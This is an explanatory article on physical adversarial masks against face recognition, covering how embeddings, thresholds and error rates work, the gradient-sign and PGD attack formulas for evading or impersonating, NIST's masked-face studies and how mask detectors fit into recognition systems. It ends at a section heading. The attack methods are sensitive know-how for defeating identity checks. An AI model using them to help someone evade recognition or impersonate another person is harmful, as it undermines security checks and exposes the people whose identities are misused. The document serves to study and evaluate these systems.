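# Physical adversarial attacks on face recognition with masks, and the role of mask detectors

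## How does a face recognition system work, and what is an adversarial example?

Face recognition systems automatically match people to images of their faces. Phones use them to unlock, airports to check travellers' identities, and surveillance systems to pick known people out of a crowd. Recognition systems make more errors when a face mask hides the mouth and nose. One partial remedy is a mask detector, a second model that judges whether the person in an image is wearing a mask. Both models learn their task from example images, and an input designed to mislead such models can make them give a wrong answer. Such a design, printed on a mask, can stop the recogniser from identifying the wearer and may also stop the detector from finding the mask.

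### From camera frame to decision

A face recognition system works in two phases, which *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) calls enrolment and recognition. During enrolment, the system reduces a reference image of each person to a compact numerical template and stores the template in a gallery. During recognition, the system reduces a new image, called the probe, in the same way and compares the result with what it has stored.

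The system processes the probe in several steps before comparing it. *Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021) describes a fully automated system in which a camera records video and a face detector finds and crops the faces in each frame. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and shifts, rotates and scales the crop to put them in standard positions. ArcFace, a widely used recognition method, uses five landmarks and a crop of only 112 by 112 pixels. Alignment has a large effect on accuracy. It raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an earlier model, from 98.87% to 99.63% on a standard benchmark, removing about two thirds of its errors, according to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026).

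A neural network next turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in ArcFace), so that embeddings of the same person's images lie close together. During training, a margin loss requires each face to lie closer to its own identity's centre than to any other by a set margin, which packs each person's images together and pushes different people apart. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) adds the margin to the angle between the embedding and its identity's centre, while *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) subtracts it from the cosine of that angle. After training, engineers discard the layer that sorted faces into the training identities and keep the part that produces embeddings, so the system can handle people whom the network never saw in training.

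To compare two embeddings a and b, systems usually compute their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when each is drawn as an arrow from a common origin:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. cos(a, b) ranges from −1 to 1, and equals 1 when a and b point in the same direction. Some systems instead use Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between a and b, where a smaller number means a closer match. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the two measures rank candidates in the same order, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

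In the last step, the system declares a match if the similarity reaches a threshold that its operator chose in advance. In verification, it compares the probe only with the person the user claims to be. In identification, it searches the whole gallery. Kim and colleagues divide identification into closed retrieval, which assumes that the person is in the gallery and only ranks the candidates, and open search, which must also detect when the person is not there. A watchlist camera runs an open search, so the threshold matters there as much as it does at a passport gate.

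### Two kinds of error

A system with a threshold can make two kinds of error. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that score below the threshold, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that score at or above it. An invented example with three-number embeddings shows how the two rates depend on each other. Ana's stored embedding is (2, 2, 1). Every embedding in the example has Euclidean length 3, so the cosine of embeddings a and b is a · b divided by 9. The system receives four probes, each submitted with the claim "I am Ana".

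| Probe | Embedding | Similarity to Ana | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, facing the camera | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 | match | match |
| Ana, head turned | (3, 0, 0) | 0.67 | match | no match (error) |
| Ben | (2, 2, −1) | 0.78 | match (error) | no match |
| Cleo | (0, 0, 3) | 0.33 | no match | no match |

At a threshold of 0.6, the system accepts Ana both times but also accepts Ben, so the FNMR is 0 and the FMR is one half. At 0.8, it rejects Ben but also rejects Ana once, so the FNMR is one half and the FMR is 0. Ben scores higher than Ana does with her head turned, so no threshold gets all four comparisons right without a better embedding.

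Operators usually handle this trade-off by fixing the FMR first. For *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, a test series of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) scored a very large number of different-person comparisons and set the threshold so that only the permitted fraction reached it. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms they tested wrongly rejected about 0.3% of unmasked travellers. Measuring such a low FMR requires many comparisons. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models, notes that one popular benchmark has only 3,000 different-person pairs, so at an FMR of 0.01% fewer than one pair should pass, which is too few to estimate the rate.

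Many papers report the true accept rate (TAR) at a fixed false accept rate (FAR). The TAR is 1 − FNMR, and the FAR in these papers is the FMR. For identification, the usual measure is the top-1 or rank-1 rate, the share of probes for which the right person ranks first among the candidates. A system can have a good rank-1 rate and a poor FNMR. If the gallery also holds Ben, enrolled as (1, 2, −2), then the image of Ana with her head turned scores 0.67 against her own entry and 0.33 against his. She ranks first, which counts as a rank-1 success, but an open search with a threshold of 0.8 would return no match.

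Results on altered faces depend partly on how a study sets the threshold and how it treats faces that the face detector misses. *AIFR* (2026), a study of faces changed by make-up and by conversion to cartoon style, sets its thresholds using unaltered faces and keeps them fixed when testing the altered ones. This is also the right procedure for measuring an attack, since a deployed system does not adjust its threshold in response to an attacker. Ngan and colleagues give a low similarity score to any comparison for which the software failed to produce a template, so a missed face raises the FNMR. Zolfi and colleagues calculate their recognition rate only over the video frames in which the detector found a face. A mask that prevents detection would therefore look like a success for the wearer under Ngan and colleagues' method, but Zolfi and colleagues' method would exclude the frames in which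 the face was missed.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known case in which an image classifier labeled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice.

The method reverses the logic of training. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image x to make the loss larger. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇L, has one entry for each pixel value, and that entry gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if the value rose slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues keep only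 the sign of each entry and move every pixel value by the same small amount ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

where y is the correct label. Each change is tiny, but all of them push the loss the same way, and an image has a great many pixel values. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632. Suppose a model simply adds these up with weights of average size 0.01. Changing each value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of its weight's sign then moves the output by about 1.5. Random noise of the same strength has an expected effect of zero, because its pushes in one direction cancel those in the other. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough for the same accumulation to work on them.

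A single step relies on the gradient at the starting image, and the gradient changes as the image moves. The stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), as:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

The subscript t counts the steps, and α is the size of each step. The symbol Π stands for projection. If a step takes the image outside the set of images the attacker may use, projection moves it to the nearest image in that set. In the usual laboratory setting, the set contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε.

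PGD may stop at an image that is only better than its neighbours, so a failed run does not prove that a model is safe. Mądry and colleagues examined how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture from this that other attacks using only gradients will not do much better. PGD has since become the standard attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

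### Evasion and impersonation

A face recogniser in use has no fixed list of labels to get wrong, only distances between embeddings, so the attacker needs a different objective. Write f(x) for the embedding of image x. In evasion the attacker wants the system not to recognise them, and lowers the similarity to their own stored embedding. In impersonation the attacker wants the system to take them for a particular other person, and raises the similarity to that person's embedding:

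- evasion: make cos(f(x), e_own) as small as possible
- impersonation: make cos(f(x), e_target) as large as possible

PGD works the same way here, with cosine similarity in place of the loss. The attacker steps against the similarity's gradient to evade recognition and along it to impersonate someone. Zolfi and colleagues aimed for evasion and lowered the similarity as far as they could, rather than stopping at a particular threshold, because thresholds differ between systems.

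Impersonation is usually harder than evasion. In the invented example, Ana's front-facing probe scores 0.89 against her own entry and 0 against Ben's. At a threshold of 0.8, she evades recognition once her score drops by about 0.09, whichever way her embedding moves. To pass as Ben, she must raise her score against his entry from 0 to 0.8, which means moving her embedding towards his. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 makes evasion harder but impersonation easier, so an operator cannot use the threshold to guard against both. The two attacks also affect different statistics, because evasion raises the FNMR for the people who attempt it and impersonation produces false matches.

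### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can change

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals, including its architecture and weights. An attack that uses this access is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker lacks this access and has two main options. The attacker can send the system chosen images and learn from its answers, or build the adversarial example on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Transferability is the degree to which an adversarial example built on one model works on another.

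Adversarial examples made on one model often transfer to another, but not always. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network that reads handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples made with its own gradients, but only 40.9% of those made on a second network trained to resist such attacks. A white-box result therefore tends to overstate what an attacker without access to the model could achieve, and a black-box result depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target. Attackers can improve transfer by optimising against several models at once. Zolfi and colleagues averaged the similarity over a group of recognition models, reasoning that a pattern that works on all of them is more likely to work on one the attacker has never seen.

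Attacks also differ in where the change takes place. A digital attack edits the image file, so the model receives the exact pixel values that the attacker computed. A physical attack alters something in front of the camera, so the pattern must still work despite the effects of printing, lighting and head movement. Someone who edits a file can change every pixel but must keep each change faint, while someone who wears a mask can change only the part of the image that the mask covers, but with colours as strong as the printer allows. A printed mask is visible to anyone nearby, so it does not fit Kilany and Mahfouz's description of adversarial changes to a face image as imperceptible to the human eye. Its pattern only needs to avoid looking suspicious.

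## Why do ordinary masks make face recognition less accurate?

Even an ordinary mask can cause recognition errors because it covers part of the face. Anyone testing an adversarial mask therefore has to compare it with an ordinary one to see how much of the effect comes from the pattern.

### How a mask interferes with each step

Masks can cause errors before the image reaches the recognition network. A face detector trained mostly on bare faces may miss a masked one. If it does find the face, the software must then align it. ArcFace uses five landmarks for alignment, and a mask usually covers three of them, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth, so the software must estimate their positions from the visible part of the face. A poor estimate shifts, tilts or stretches the crop, which moves the eyes away from their usual position in the network's input. Some algorithms also produce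 no template when they find too little usable face.

Even when the face crop is well aligned, a mask causes two problems. First, it hides the nose, mouth and chin, whose shapes help to tell people apart, so the network must rely mainly on the periocular region, the area around the eyes. Second, the network computes the embedding from every pixel in the crop, including those that show the mask, and a network trained on bare faces has not learned to ignore them. The mask's colour and outline can therefore shift the embedding in ways unrelated to the wearer's identity. Better training can reduce this shift, but it cannot recover the facial detail that the mask hides.

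### What NIST measured in 2020

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two large studies of masked faces in 2020. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, July 2020) covers 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, November 2020) adds 65 newer algorithms and gives results for 152 in all.

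Both studies used about 6.2 million photographs from US immigration records. The reference images were a million portraits from applications for immigration benefits, taken indoors against a white background. The probes were 5.2 million webcam pictures of travellers at the border, where the lighting was less even and head positions varied more. Software located the facial landmarks in each probe and drew a solid mask over the lower face. The team ran 3.2 million same-person comparisons and 200 million different-person comparisons. They set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000 on unmasked images and used the same threshold for masked ones. The same photographs were tested with and without masks, so only the masks could have changed the error rates.

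For the most accurate algorithms, the false non-match rate (FNMR) rose from about 0.3% without a mask to about 5% with a wide mask that reached almost to the eyes. Although that mask covers around 70% of the face, they could still verify about 95% of people from little more than the eyes, eyebrows and forehead, which is good evidence that the area around the eyes holds a lot of identifying information.

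Many other algorithms did far worse. Among those with an FNMR below 1% on bare faces, some pre-pandemic algorithms rejected 20% to 50% of masked images, and some newer ones still rejected 10% to 40%. An algorithm's accuracy on bare faces therefore did not reliably predict its accuracy on masked ones. Ngan and colleagues point out that a second attempt works when the traveller can correct a bad pose or expression, but a mask may cause the same failure every time.

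NIST also counted how often each algorithm produced no template in 10,000 sample images for each type of mask. Comparing those counts with the FNMRs helps separate the causes of failure. The figures below are for a wide, light-blue mask with typical nose coverage.

| Developer and submission date | FNMR, no mask | FNMR, masked | Masked images with no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint, November 2019 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
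| Dahua, December 2019 | 0.4% | 17.8% | 12.6% |
| Dahua, August 2020 | 0.3% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Idemia, October 2019 | 1.1% | 64.7% | 0.7% |
| Idemia, July 2020 | 0.5% | 5.4% | 0.7% |

Dahua's older algorithm failed mostly because it produced no template for one masked image in eight. Its successor produced a template every time, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) fell by almost two thirds. Idemia's older algorithm produced a template for more than 99% of masked images but still rejected nearly two thirds of the people in them, so the fault lay in the alignment or the embedding. Idemia's next version produced templates at the same rate but made a twelfth as many errors. NIST's counts don't distinguish bad alignment from a bad embedding, because an algorithm can produce a template from a badly placed crop without reporting a failure.

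The typical improvement was smaller. The median FNMR on masked faces was only about 25% lower for the newer algorithms than for the pre-pandemic ones. In *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*, a conference talk that October, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) estimated that masks had set the technology back by two to three years.

### Coverage, shape and colour

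Errors rose with the area the mask covered. For the median newer algorithm, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the FNMR by about 6, one in the usual position by about 20, and one reaching nearly to the eyes by about 30. The July study found factors of 10, 25 and 36 for the older algorithms. Wide masks produced about 1.5 times as many false non-matches as rounder N95-type masks, which cover less of the cheeks. NIST included the lowest position because checkpoint staff could reasonably ask a traveller to pull the mask below the nose briefly.

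Lost features can explain the effects of coverage and shape, but not the effect of colour, because a red mask hides as much of the face as a white one. Many algorithms made more errors with red and black masks than with white and light-blue ones. One that the software company Cyberlink submitted in July 2020 rejected 13% of people in white masks, 14% in light blue, 16% in black and 43% in red. It failed to produce a template for only 7% of the red-masked images, so most of the extra errors arose in alignment or in the embedding. Ngan and colleagues do not know why colour matters. Deepglint's algorithm rejected between 2.3% and 2.5% of people in all four colours, which suggests that the sensitivity depends on how a developer builds and trains the model. If plain red can triple a model's error rate, an adversarial mask with a pattern optimised against that model can probably raise it further.

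NIST used software to add digital masks to photographs of people who weren't wearing real ones. Each mask was fitted to the face and had a single colour, with no texture or pattern. Ngan and colleagues list several effects that this leaves out. A dark mask may cause a camera to brighten the whole picture and overexpose the eyes, while a white one may have the opposite effect. Real masks fit some faces badly, and patterned fabric might cause more errors in locating the face. The studies also covered only verification, with people who were mostly looking at the camera. Their figures are therefore a better guide to how algorithms compare under a uniform covering than to error rates at a real checkpoint. The studies did not cover masks printed with a face or an adversarial pattern.

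### False matches when both people wear masks

The effect of masks on the false match rate (FMR) depends on which images show them. When only the probe was masked, the FMR usually fell by less than half. A small part of this fall comes from images without a template, because NIST gives them a low score that cannot produce a false match. When both the probe and the reference were masked, the FMR of most algorithms rose to between 10 and 100 times its usual level at the same threshold. A system set to accept 1 impostor in 100,000 would then accept between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. For many algorithms, the false non-match rate (FNMR) was also lower with two masks than with one.

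A shift common to all masked faces would explain this pattern, and a simplified model shows how. Suppose that every bare face has an embedding of length 1, and that a mask adds the same vector to each of them. This vector has length k and is at right angles to the embeddings of the bare faces. If two bare images have similarity s, then masking them changes the similarity to:

- one image masked: s / √(1 + k²)
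- both images masked: (s + k²) / (1 + k²)

This example uses k = 0.75, a threshold of 0.6, and invented starting similarities of 0.70 for two images of the same person and 0.40 for images of two different people.

| Images compared | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Neither masked | 0.70, match | 0.40, no match |
| One masked | 0.56, no match (error) | 0.32, no match |
| Both masked | 0.81, match | 0.62, match (error) |

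Same-person and different-person similarities both fall when only one image has a mask, because the other image lacks the added vector, and both rise when both images have masks, because they share it. The model correctly predicts the direction of these changes but not their size. Lowering every different-person similarity by a fifth would normally cut the FMR by far more than the factor of two that NIST found. A likely reason is that a real mask also hides features that distinguish people, which makes strangers look more alike and offsets part of the drop.

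NIST tested masked reference images with airports in mind, where a passenger might enrol at check-in while wearing a mask and keep it on through later checkpoints. In such a system, an impostor wearing a plain mask with no adversarial design has a better chance of passing as another passenger.

Two algorithms, Idemia's from July 2020 and one from the company Pensees, kept roughly the same FMR whether neither, one or both of the images were masked. Ngan and colleagues suggest that developers could achieve this by using a mask detector to determine when the system should compare only the regions around the eyes.

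### What masked reference images can recover

An operator can change the stored embeddings even if they cannot change the recognition network. Before testing their adversarial mask, Zolfi and colleagues measured how much this helps. Using a 100-layer ArcFace network, they computed two versions of the stored embedding for each of 100 people from a public collection of face photographs. The first version was the average of the embeddings of five images. For the second, they added a copy of each image with a digital mask in blue, black or white, chosen at random, and averaged all ten embeddings. They then compared the people's remaining photographs with both versions.

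| Stored embedding made from | No mask | Blue mask | Black mask | White mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare images only | 0.732 | 0.399 | 0.407 | 0.428 |
| Bare and masked images | 0.682 | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.561 |

A blue mask lowered the average cosine similarity between images of the same person from 0.732 to 0.399. Adding masked copies at enrolment raised it to 0.547, recovering a little under half of the loss, but lowered the similarity for bare faces by 0.05. The software made the masked copies from the same five photographs, so they contain no new information about anyone's face. They add the effect of the mask to the stored embedding, so the gain suggests that a good part of the original loss came from the shift in the embedding and not from the hidden features.

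The result may be less good in practice for two reasons. The enrolment and test masks were of the same three types, so the method might help less with other mask designs. The table also covers only same-person comparisons. Adding the effect of a mask to a stored embedding should also bring it closer to the embeddings of other masked people, and NIST's results for pairs of masked images show that the risk of false matches can be serious. An operator who enrols people this way should remeasure the FMR on masked strangers before keeping the old threshold.

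### Training networks on masked faces

Developers can also retrain the network. They usually draw masks onto part of an existing training set, so that the network trains on both bare and masked images of the same people. The training loss then penalises the network whenever the mask moves the embedding away from those of the person's other images. Other methods leave the network unchanged and work on its output. *MFR 2021* (Boutros, Damer and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method in which an added component converts the embedding of a masked face into an estimate of the bare face's embedding. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) describes other methods that try to find and suppress the features that a covering has corrupted. More recent methods combine an embedding of the whole face with one of the periocular region.

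*MFR 2021* reports on a competition that tested such methods on real masks. The organisers collected webcam videos from 47 people, who recorded themselves at home on three days wearing masks of their own choice. Ten teams submitted 18 working entries, which the organisers compared with a standard ArcFace network not specially trained for masks. They ranked accuracy by the false non-match rate at a false match rate of 1%, using bare reference images and masked probes. ArcFace's false non-match rate was 6.0%. The best entry, from the Chinese company TYAI, reached 5.1% after training on a dataset in which half the images had synthetic masks. Eight of the 18 entries did worse than ArcFace.

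This is a much smaller gain than the best developers achieved in NIST's tests, probably partly because of the threshold. An FMR of 1% is a thousand times more permissive than NIST's setting, so same-person pairs can still match even when masks lower their similarity scores. At an FMR of 0.1%, the gap between TYAI and ArcFace was wider, at 5.5% against 7.2%. The organisers also removed every pair in which the face detector had failed, which was 4.4% of the total. If failures were equally common among same-person pairs, counting them as rejections, as NIST does, would raise TYAI's 5.1% to about 9.3% and ArcFace's 6.0% to about 10.2%. Nearly half of the best entry's errors would then come from face detection, which no team had the chance to improve.

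For another entry, a team from the University of Ljubljana cropped each image to the part of the face above the mask and fed it to an existing network without further training. Its FNMR was 5.8%, slightly lower than ArcFace's with the whole image. At an FMR of 0.1%, however, its FNMR was 8.3%, compared with 7.2% for ArcFace. The two networks differ in design and training, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the useful information in a masked image lies above the mask.

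A team from Istanbul Technical University fine-tuned its network on fewer than a thousand photographs of real masked faces and came third on accuracy, with an error rate of 5.6%. Boutros and colleagues doubt that simulated masks reproduce the effect of real ones, and criticize NIST's July study for the same reason. The competition results are inconclusive on this point, because the winner trained only on synthetic masks. Two other entries, otherwise nearly identical, tested whether it helps to have the network also predict if the person is wearing a mask. The error rate was 5.70% with this extra task and 5.69% without it.

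Interest was high enough in 2021 for a second contest, the *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (2021), which used the much larger WebFace260M collection.

### Accuracy since 2020

NIST has kept testing algorithms on masked faces, but its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* page, updated in March 2025, still lists the November 2020 study as its report on the subject. Later results are available from companies that ranked well. Samsung SDS's *Brightics Visual Search Claims 6th Place in NIST FRVT "Face Mask Effects" Category* reports that the company's algorithm came sixth in September 2022, with an FNMR of 1.27% at an FMR of 1 in 100,000. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* reports that in December 2023 the best algorithm rejected 0.60% of masked probes, while the best result on bare faces was 0.13%. These results are for an FMR of 1 in a million, which is stricter than in the 2020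 studies.

The lowest error rate for a typical wide mask in November 2020 was 2.4%, so the best algorithms had cut their errors on masked faces by about three quarters in three years. A mask still more than quadrupled the error rate. These results are for the leading commercial products on digital masks, and an average system could do much worse.

*Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent detailed figures. The paper is a corrected version of a 2025 conference paper on airport security checks. It compares networks of different designs on 100,000 pairs of bare faces and 100,000 pairs with masks. What it calls accuracy at a FAR of 0.01% appears to be the true accept rate.

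| Network | Bare faces | Masked faces |
|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, no masked faces in training | 98.3% | 72.6% |
| 50 layers, masked faces added | 98.2% | 84.8% |
| 100 layers, general-purpose | 99.1% | 80.9% |
| 100 layers, trained for masks | 99.1% | 90.1% |

Training on masked faces roughly halved the errors on them, with almost no loss of accuracy on bare faces. Even so, the better 100-layer network rejected about 10% of masked pairs, compared with 1% of bare pairs. That is far worse than the leading results in NIST's rankings, but the figures are not directly comparable because the photographs, masks and thresholds all differ.

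Searching a gallery was even harder. The 100-layer network trained for masks ranked the right person first for 89.6% of masked probes when the gallery held 10,000 people, but for only 80.2% when it held 100,000. For bare faces, the same increase lowered the rate only from 98.2% to 96.1%. A larger gallery contains more people with similar eyes and eyebrows, and a masked probe shows little else that could tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues drew their test images from the same web collection as their training images and have not yet tested the networks on photographs from real airport checks.

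## What does a mask detector do inside a recognition system?

Face recognition networks make more errors on masked faces than on bare ones, even when trained on masked faces, so an operator may want the system to detect masks and handle masked images differently. *Masked Faces with Faced Masks* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2022) describes adding a mask detector as a partial remedy. The detector can flag a match result as less reliable than usual, but it cannot recover the features that a mask hides.

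### How a detector works

A mask detector must find each face in the picture and judge whether it has a mask. Some developers split the job between two networks. *Real-time Face Mask Detection in Video Data* (2021) describes a pipeline in which an existing face detector crops each face and a classifier then sorts the crop as correctly masked, incorrectly masked or unmasked. This arrangement is easy to add to a recognition system, which already crops faces. However, if the face detector misses a masked face, the classifier never receives it.

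Other developers use a single network both to find faces and to classify masks. *RetinaFaceMask* (Fan and Jiang, 2020) starts with many preset boxes across the picture. For each box, the network outputs four numbers that shift and resize it to fit a face. It also outputs a probability for each of four classes: background, no mask, correctly worn mask and incorrectly worn mask. The software then discards boxes with low probabilities and removes duplicates that overlap heavily.

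A simpler detector has only two classes. The network computes a raw score m for "masked" and a raw score u for "unmasked", and converts them into a probability:

p(masked) = 1 / (1 + e^(u − m))

The system flags a face as masked if the detector's estimated probability of a mask reaches a cut-off, often 0.5. With a lower cut-off, the system misses fewer masks but wrongly flags more bare faces.

### What detectors learn from

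Many detectors get their masked training faces from MAFA, a collection of 30,811 internet images with 35,806 covered faces, according to *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022). Bare faces often come from WIDER FACE, a general face-detection dataset. *WearMask* (2021), which describes a browser-based detector, notes that MAFA's bounding boxes start below the eyebrows while WIDER FACE's cover the whole face. A network trained on both could learn to tell masked faces from bare ones partly by how they are framed, so *WearMask* adjusted the boxes to a common standard.

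Software can also produce training images in bulk. MaskedFace-Net contains more than 130,000 pictures made by digitally adding a blue medical mask to a photo of a bare face. The WearMask team avoided such images because they worried that the detector would work less well on real masks.

MAFA is older than the pandemic, but Fan and Jiang later relabelled it for public health, to show whether people were wearing masks that protect against infection. They labelled faces covered by a hand or a traditional Chinese veil as unmasked. *A Comprehensive Survey of Masked Faces* (2024) describes another dataset that labels hand-covered faces as unmasked. These labels make sense for public health, but a recogniser loses the nose and mouth whether a mask, a hand or a veil hides them. If a developer reuses a detector trained on these labels for face recognition, it may therefore classify a face as unmasked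 even though the lower half is hidden.

### How accurate detectors are

Studies usually report average precision. Precision is the share of the detector's "masked" results that are correct, and recall is the share of masked faces it finds. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall as the confidence cut-off changes, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over the classes. A result counts as correct only if the predicted box also overlaps the true one enough.

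Fan and Jiang's mask detector reached an mAP of 94.8% on AIZOO, a dataset that combines parts of MAFA and WIDER FACE. A smaller version of their network scored 92.0% on AIZOO but only 59.8% on their relabelled MAFA images, which have three classes and include more blurred and low-resolution faces. A good score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector will be accurate on other data.

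Label errors also limit what these scores can show. *Development of a face mask detection pipeline for mask-wearing monitoring* (2021) reports a check of the 5,082 faces in AIZOO's test set that changed 82 labels from "mask" to "no mask", nearly 5% of the faces labelled as masked. Some of the changes reflect a stricter definition that counts only medical and pollution masks. Even so, a lead of one or two points on the original labels is weak evidence that one detector is better.

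An operator also needs to know how often the detector misses masks and how often it raises false alarms at the cut-off in use. *Face Quality @ Idemia* (Gentric, 2021) reports both rates for image-checking software from the French company Idemia. On annotated photographs, the software missed 0.28% of masks and raised false alarms on 0.28% of bare faces. In the test with synthetic masks, it missed 0.004% of masks and raised false alarms on 0.011% of bare faces. Testing on synthetic masks alone would have made the miss rate look 70 times lower.

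Gentric also ran the software on 3.5 million pairs of operational images, each with a document photograph and a live picture. It flagged masks in 0.002% of the document photographs and 0.074% of the live pictures. The figure for live pictures includes real masks as well as false alarms, so the false-alarm rate on them must have been well below the 0.28% measured on the annotated set. Idemia's staff could not view the operational images, so nobody could count the masks the software missed.

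### Four ways to use the result

When the detector finds a mask, the system can ask the person to remove it. This exposes the hidden features, but it works only where the person is cooperating, as at a border gate. Pulling the mask below the nose may be enough, since NIST found far fewer errors with masks in that position. A detector may struggle to confirm that position, because incorrectly worn masks make up only about 2.5% of the faces in Fan and Jiang's relabelled dataset. If the detector misses a mask, the system makes no request and may reject the person without explaining why. If it reports a mask on a bare face, the person cannot comply, so the system needs another way to let them continue.

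The system can send masked images to a periocular matcher, which uses only the area around the eyes. If the detector misses a mask, the image goes to the full-face matcher, with the same risk of error as if there were no detector. If the detector reports a mask that isn't there, the system ignores a visible nose and mouth. The person may still match, but is more likely to be rejected.

**Changing the threshold.** The right threshold depends on whether one or both images are masked. In the simplified model of masked embeddings described earlier, a threshold of 0.6 was too high when one image was masked and too low when both were. Using 0.5 for one masked image and 0.7 for two would correct both errors. In real systems, scores for the same person and for different people overlap, so lowering the threshold also accepts more strangers. NIST found that masking only the probe usually reduced the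 false match rate (FMR) by less than half, so the threshold can be lowered only slightly before the FMR exceeds its original level.

Detector errors can make this option less secure. If both people wear masks and the detector finds only one mask, the system lowers the threshold to 0.5 when it should raise it to 0.7. If the detector wrongly detects a mask on one of two bare faces, the system also lowers the threshold, which makes it easier for a stranger to match.

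A mask detector can alert staff, who can then compare the images themselves or ask for another form of identification. A false alarm wastes their time, and if the detector misses a mask, they get no warning. A missed mask matters most with a watchlist camera, where a failed match on a masked suspect looks the same as a correct non-match on a passer-by. Ngan and colleagues note that people often review cases after an automated rejection, and that analysts can correct a badly located face before the software compares it. Their studies did not measure how well people do either task.

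### NIST's example of an integrated design

Ngan and colleagues outline a system that uses a detector to choose which features to compare:

1. A mask detector examines each image.
2. If it finds no mask, the system extracts both full-face and periocular features.
3. If it finds a mask, the system extracts only periocular features.
4. The system compares full-face features when both images are unmasked, and periocular features in every other case.

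In their October 2020 talk, Ngan and colleagues show a single template that holds both sets of features. Storing both lets the system use an old passport photograph whether or not the traveller arrives in a mask, which it cannot predict.

This design tolerates some detector errors better than others. If both images show masked faces and the detector misses one mask, the system still extracts periocular features from that image, and detecting the other mask is enough to make it compare those features. If the detector misses both masks, the system compares the two masked faces using full-face features, and NIST found a sharp rise in false matches in that situation.

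If a detector misses 10% of masks and its errors are independent, it would miss both masks in 1% of pairs of images where both faces are masked. The true figure would probably be higher at an airport, because a passenger may wear the same mask at check-in and at the gate, and a detector that misses a mask once is likely to miss it again.

A false alarm at enrolment does more harm than one at the gate, which affects only a single comparison. At enrolment, it leaves only the person's periocular features in the gallery, so every later comparison is less accurate until they enrol again.

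Ngan and colleagues gave this design as an example but did not test it. The algorithms from Idemia and Pensees, which kept a steady FMR with any combination of masks, may have used a similar method, but Ngan and colleagues ran the submitted algorithms without examining how they worked.

### A worked example

An invented example compares the four uses. At a checkpoint, 1,000 masked and 1,000 unmasked travellers truthfully state who they are, and their reference photographs all show them without masks. The detector misses 10% of masks and wrongly flags 5% of bare faces, so it flags 900 masked and 50 unmasked travellers.

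The full-face matcher wrongly rejects 30% of masked travellers and 2% of unmasked ones. The periocular matcher wrongly rejects 10% of each group. Lowering the full-face matcher's threshold cuts its wrongful rejections to 20% for masked travellers and zero for unmasked ones. The example also assumes that everyone who is asked to remove a mask does so, and that staff make no mistakes.

| Response to a flagged image | Masked travellers rejected | Unmasked travellers rejected | Other costs |
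|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 300 | 20 | None |
| Ask for the mask to come off | 48 | 20 | 950 requests, 50 of them mistaken |
| Use the periocular matcher | 120 | 24 | A second matcher |
| Lower the threshold | 210 | 19 | More false matches |
| Send to staff | 30 | 19 | 950 manual checks |

With the periocular matcher, wrong rejections fall from 320 to 144. A perfect detector would reduce them to 120. Missed masks cause 20 of the 24 extra rejections, and false alarms cause the other 4. Asking people to remove their masks or sending them to staff prevents more rejections, but either option slows the queue.

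If only 20 of the 2,000 travellers wear masks, the same detector flags 18 of them and also 99 people with bare faces, so about 85% of its alerts are wrong. The periocular matcher then prevents between three and four wrong rejections of masked travellers but causes about eight among those with bare faces. A detector that helped in 2020 could therefore increase total errors today, unless the operator raises its cut-off to reduce false alarms. At Idemia's reported false-alarm rate of 0.28%, the detector would wrongly flag only five or six bare-faced travellers, which would almost eliminate the problem.

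### Why patterned and faced masks are harder to detect

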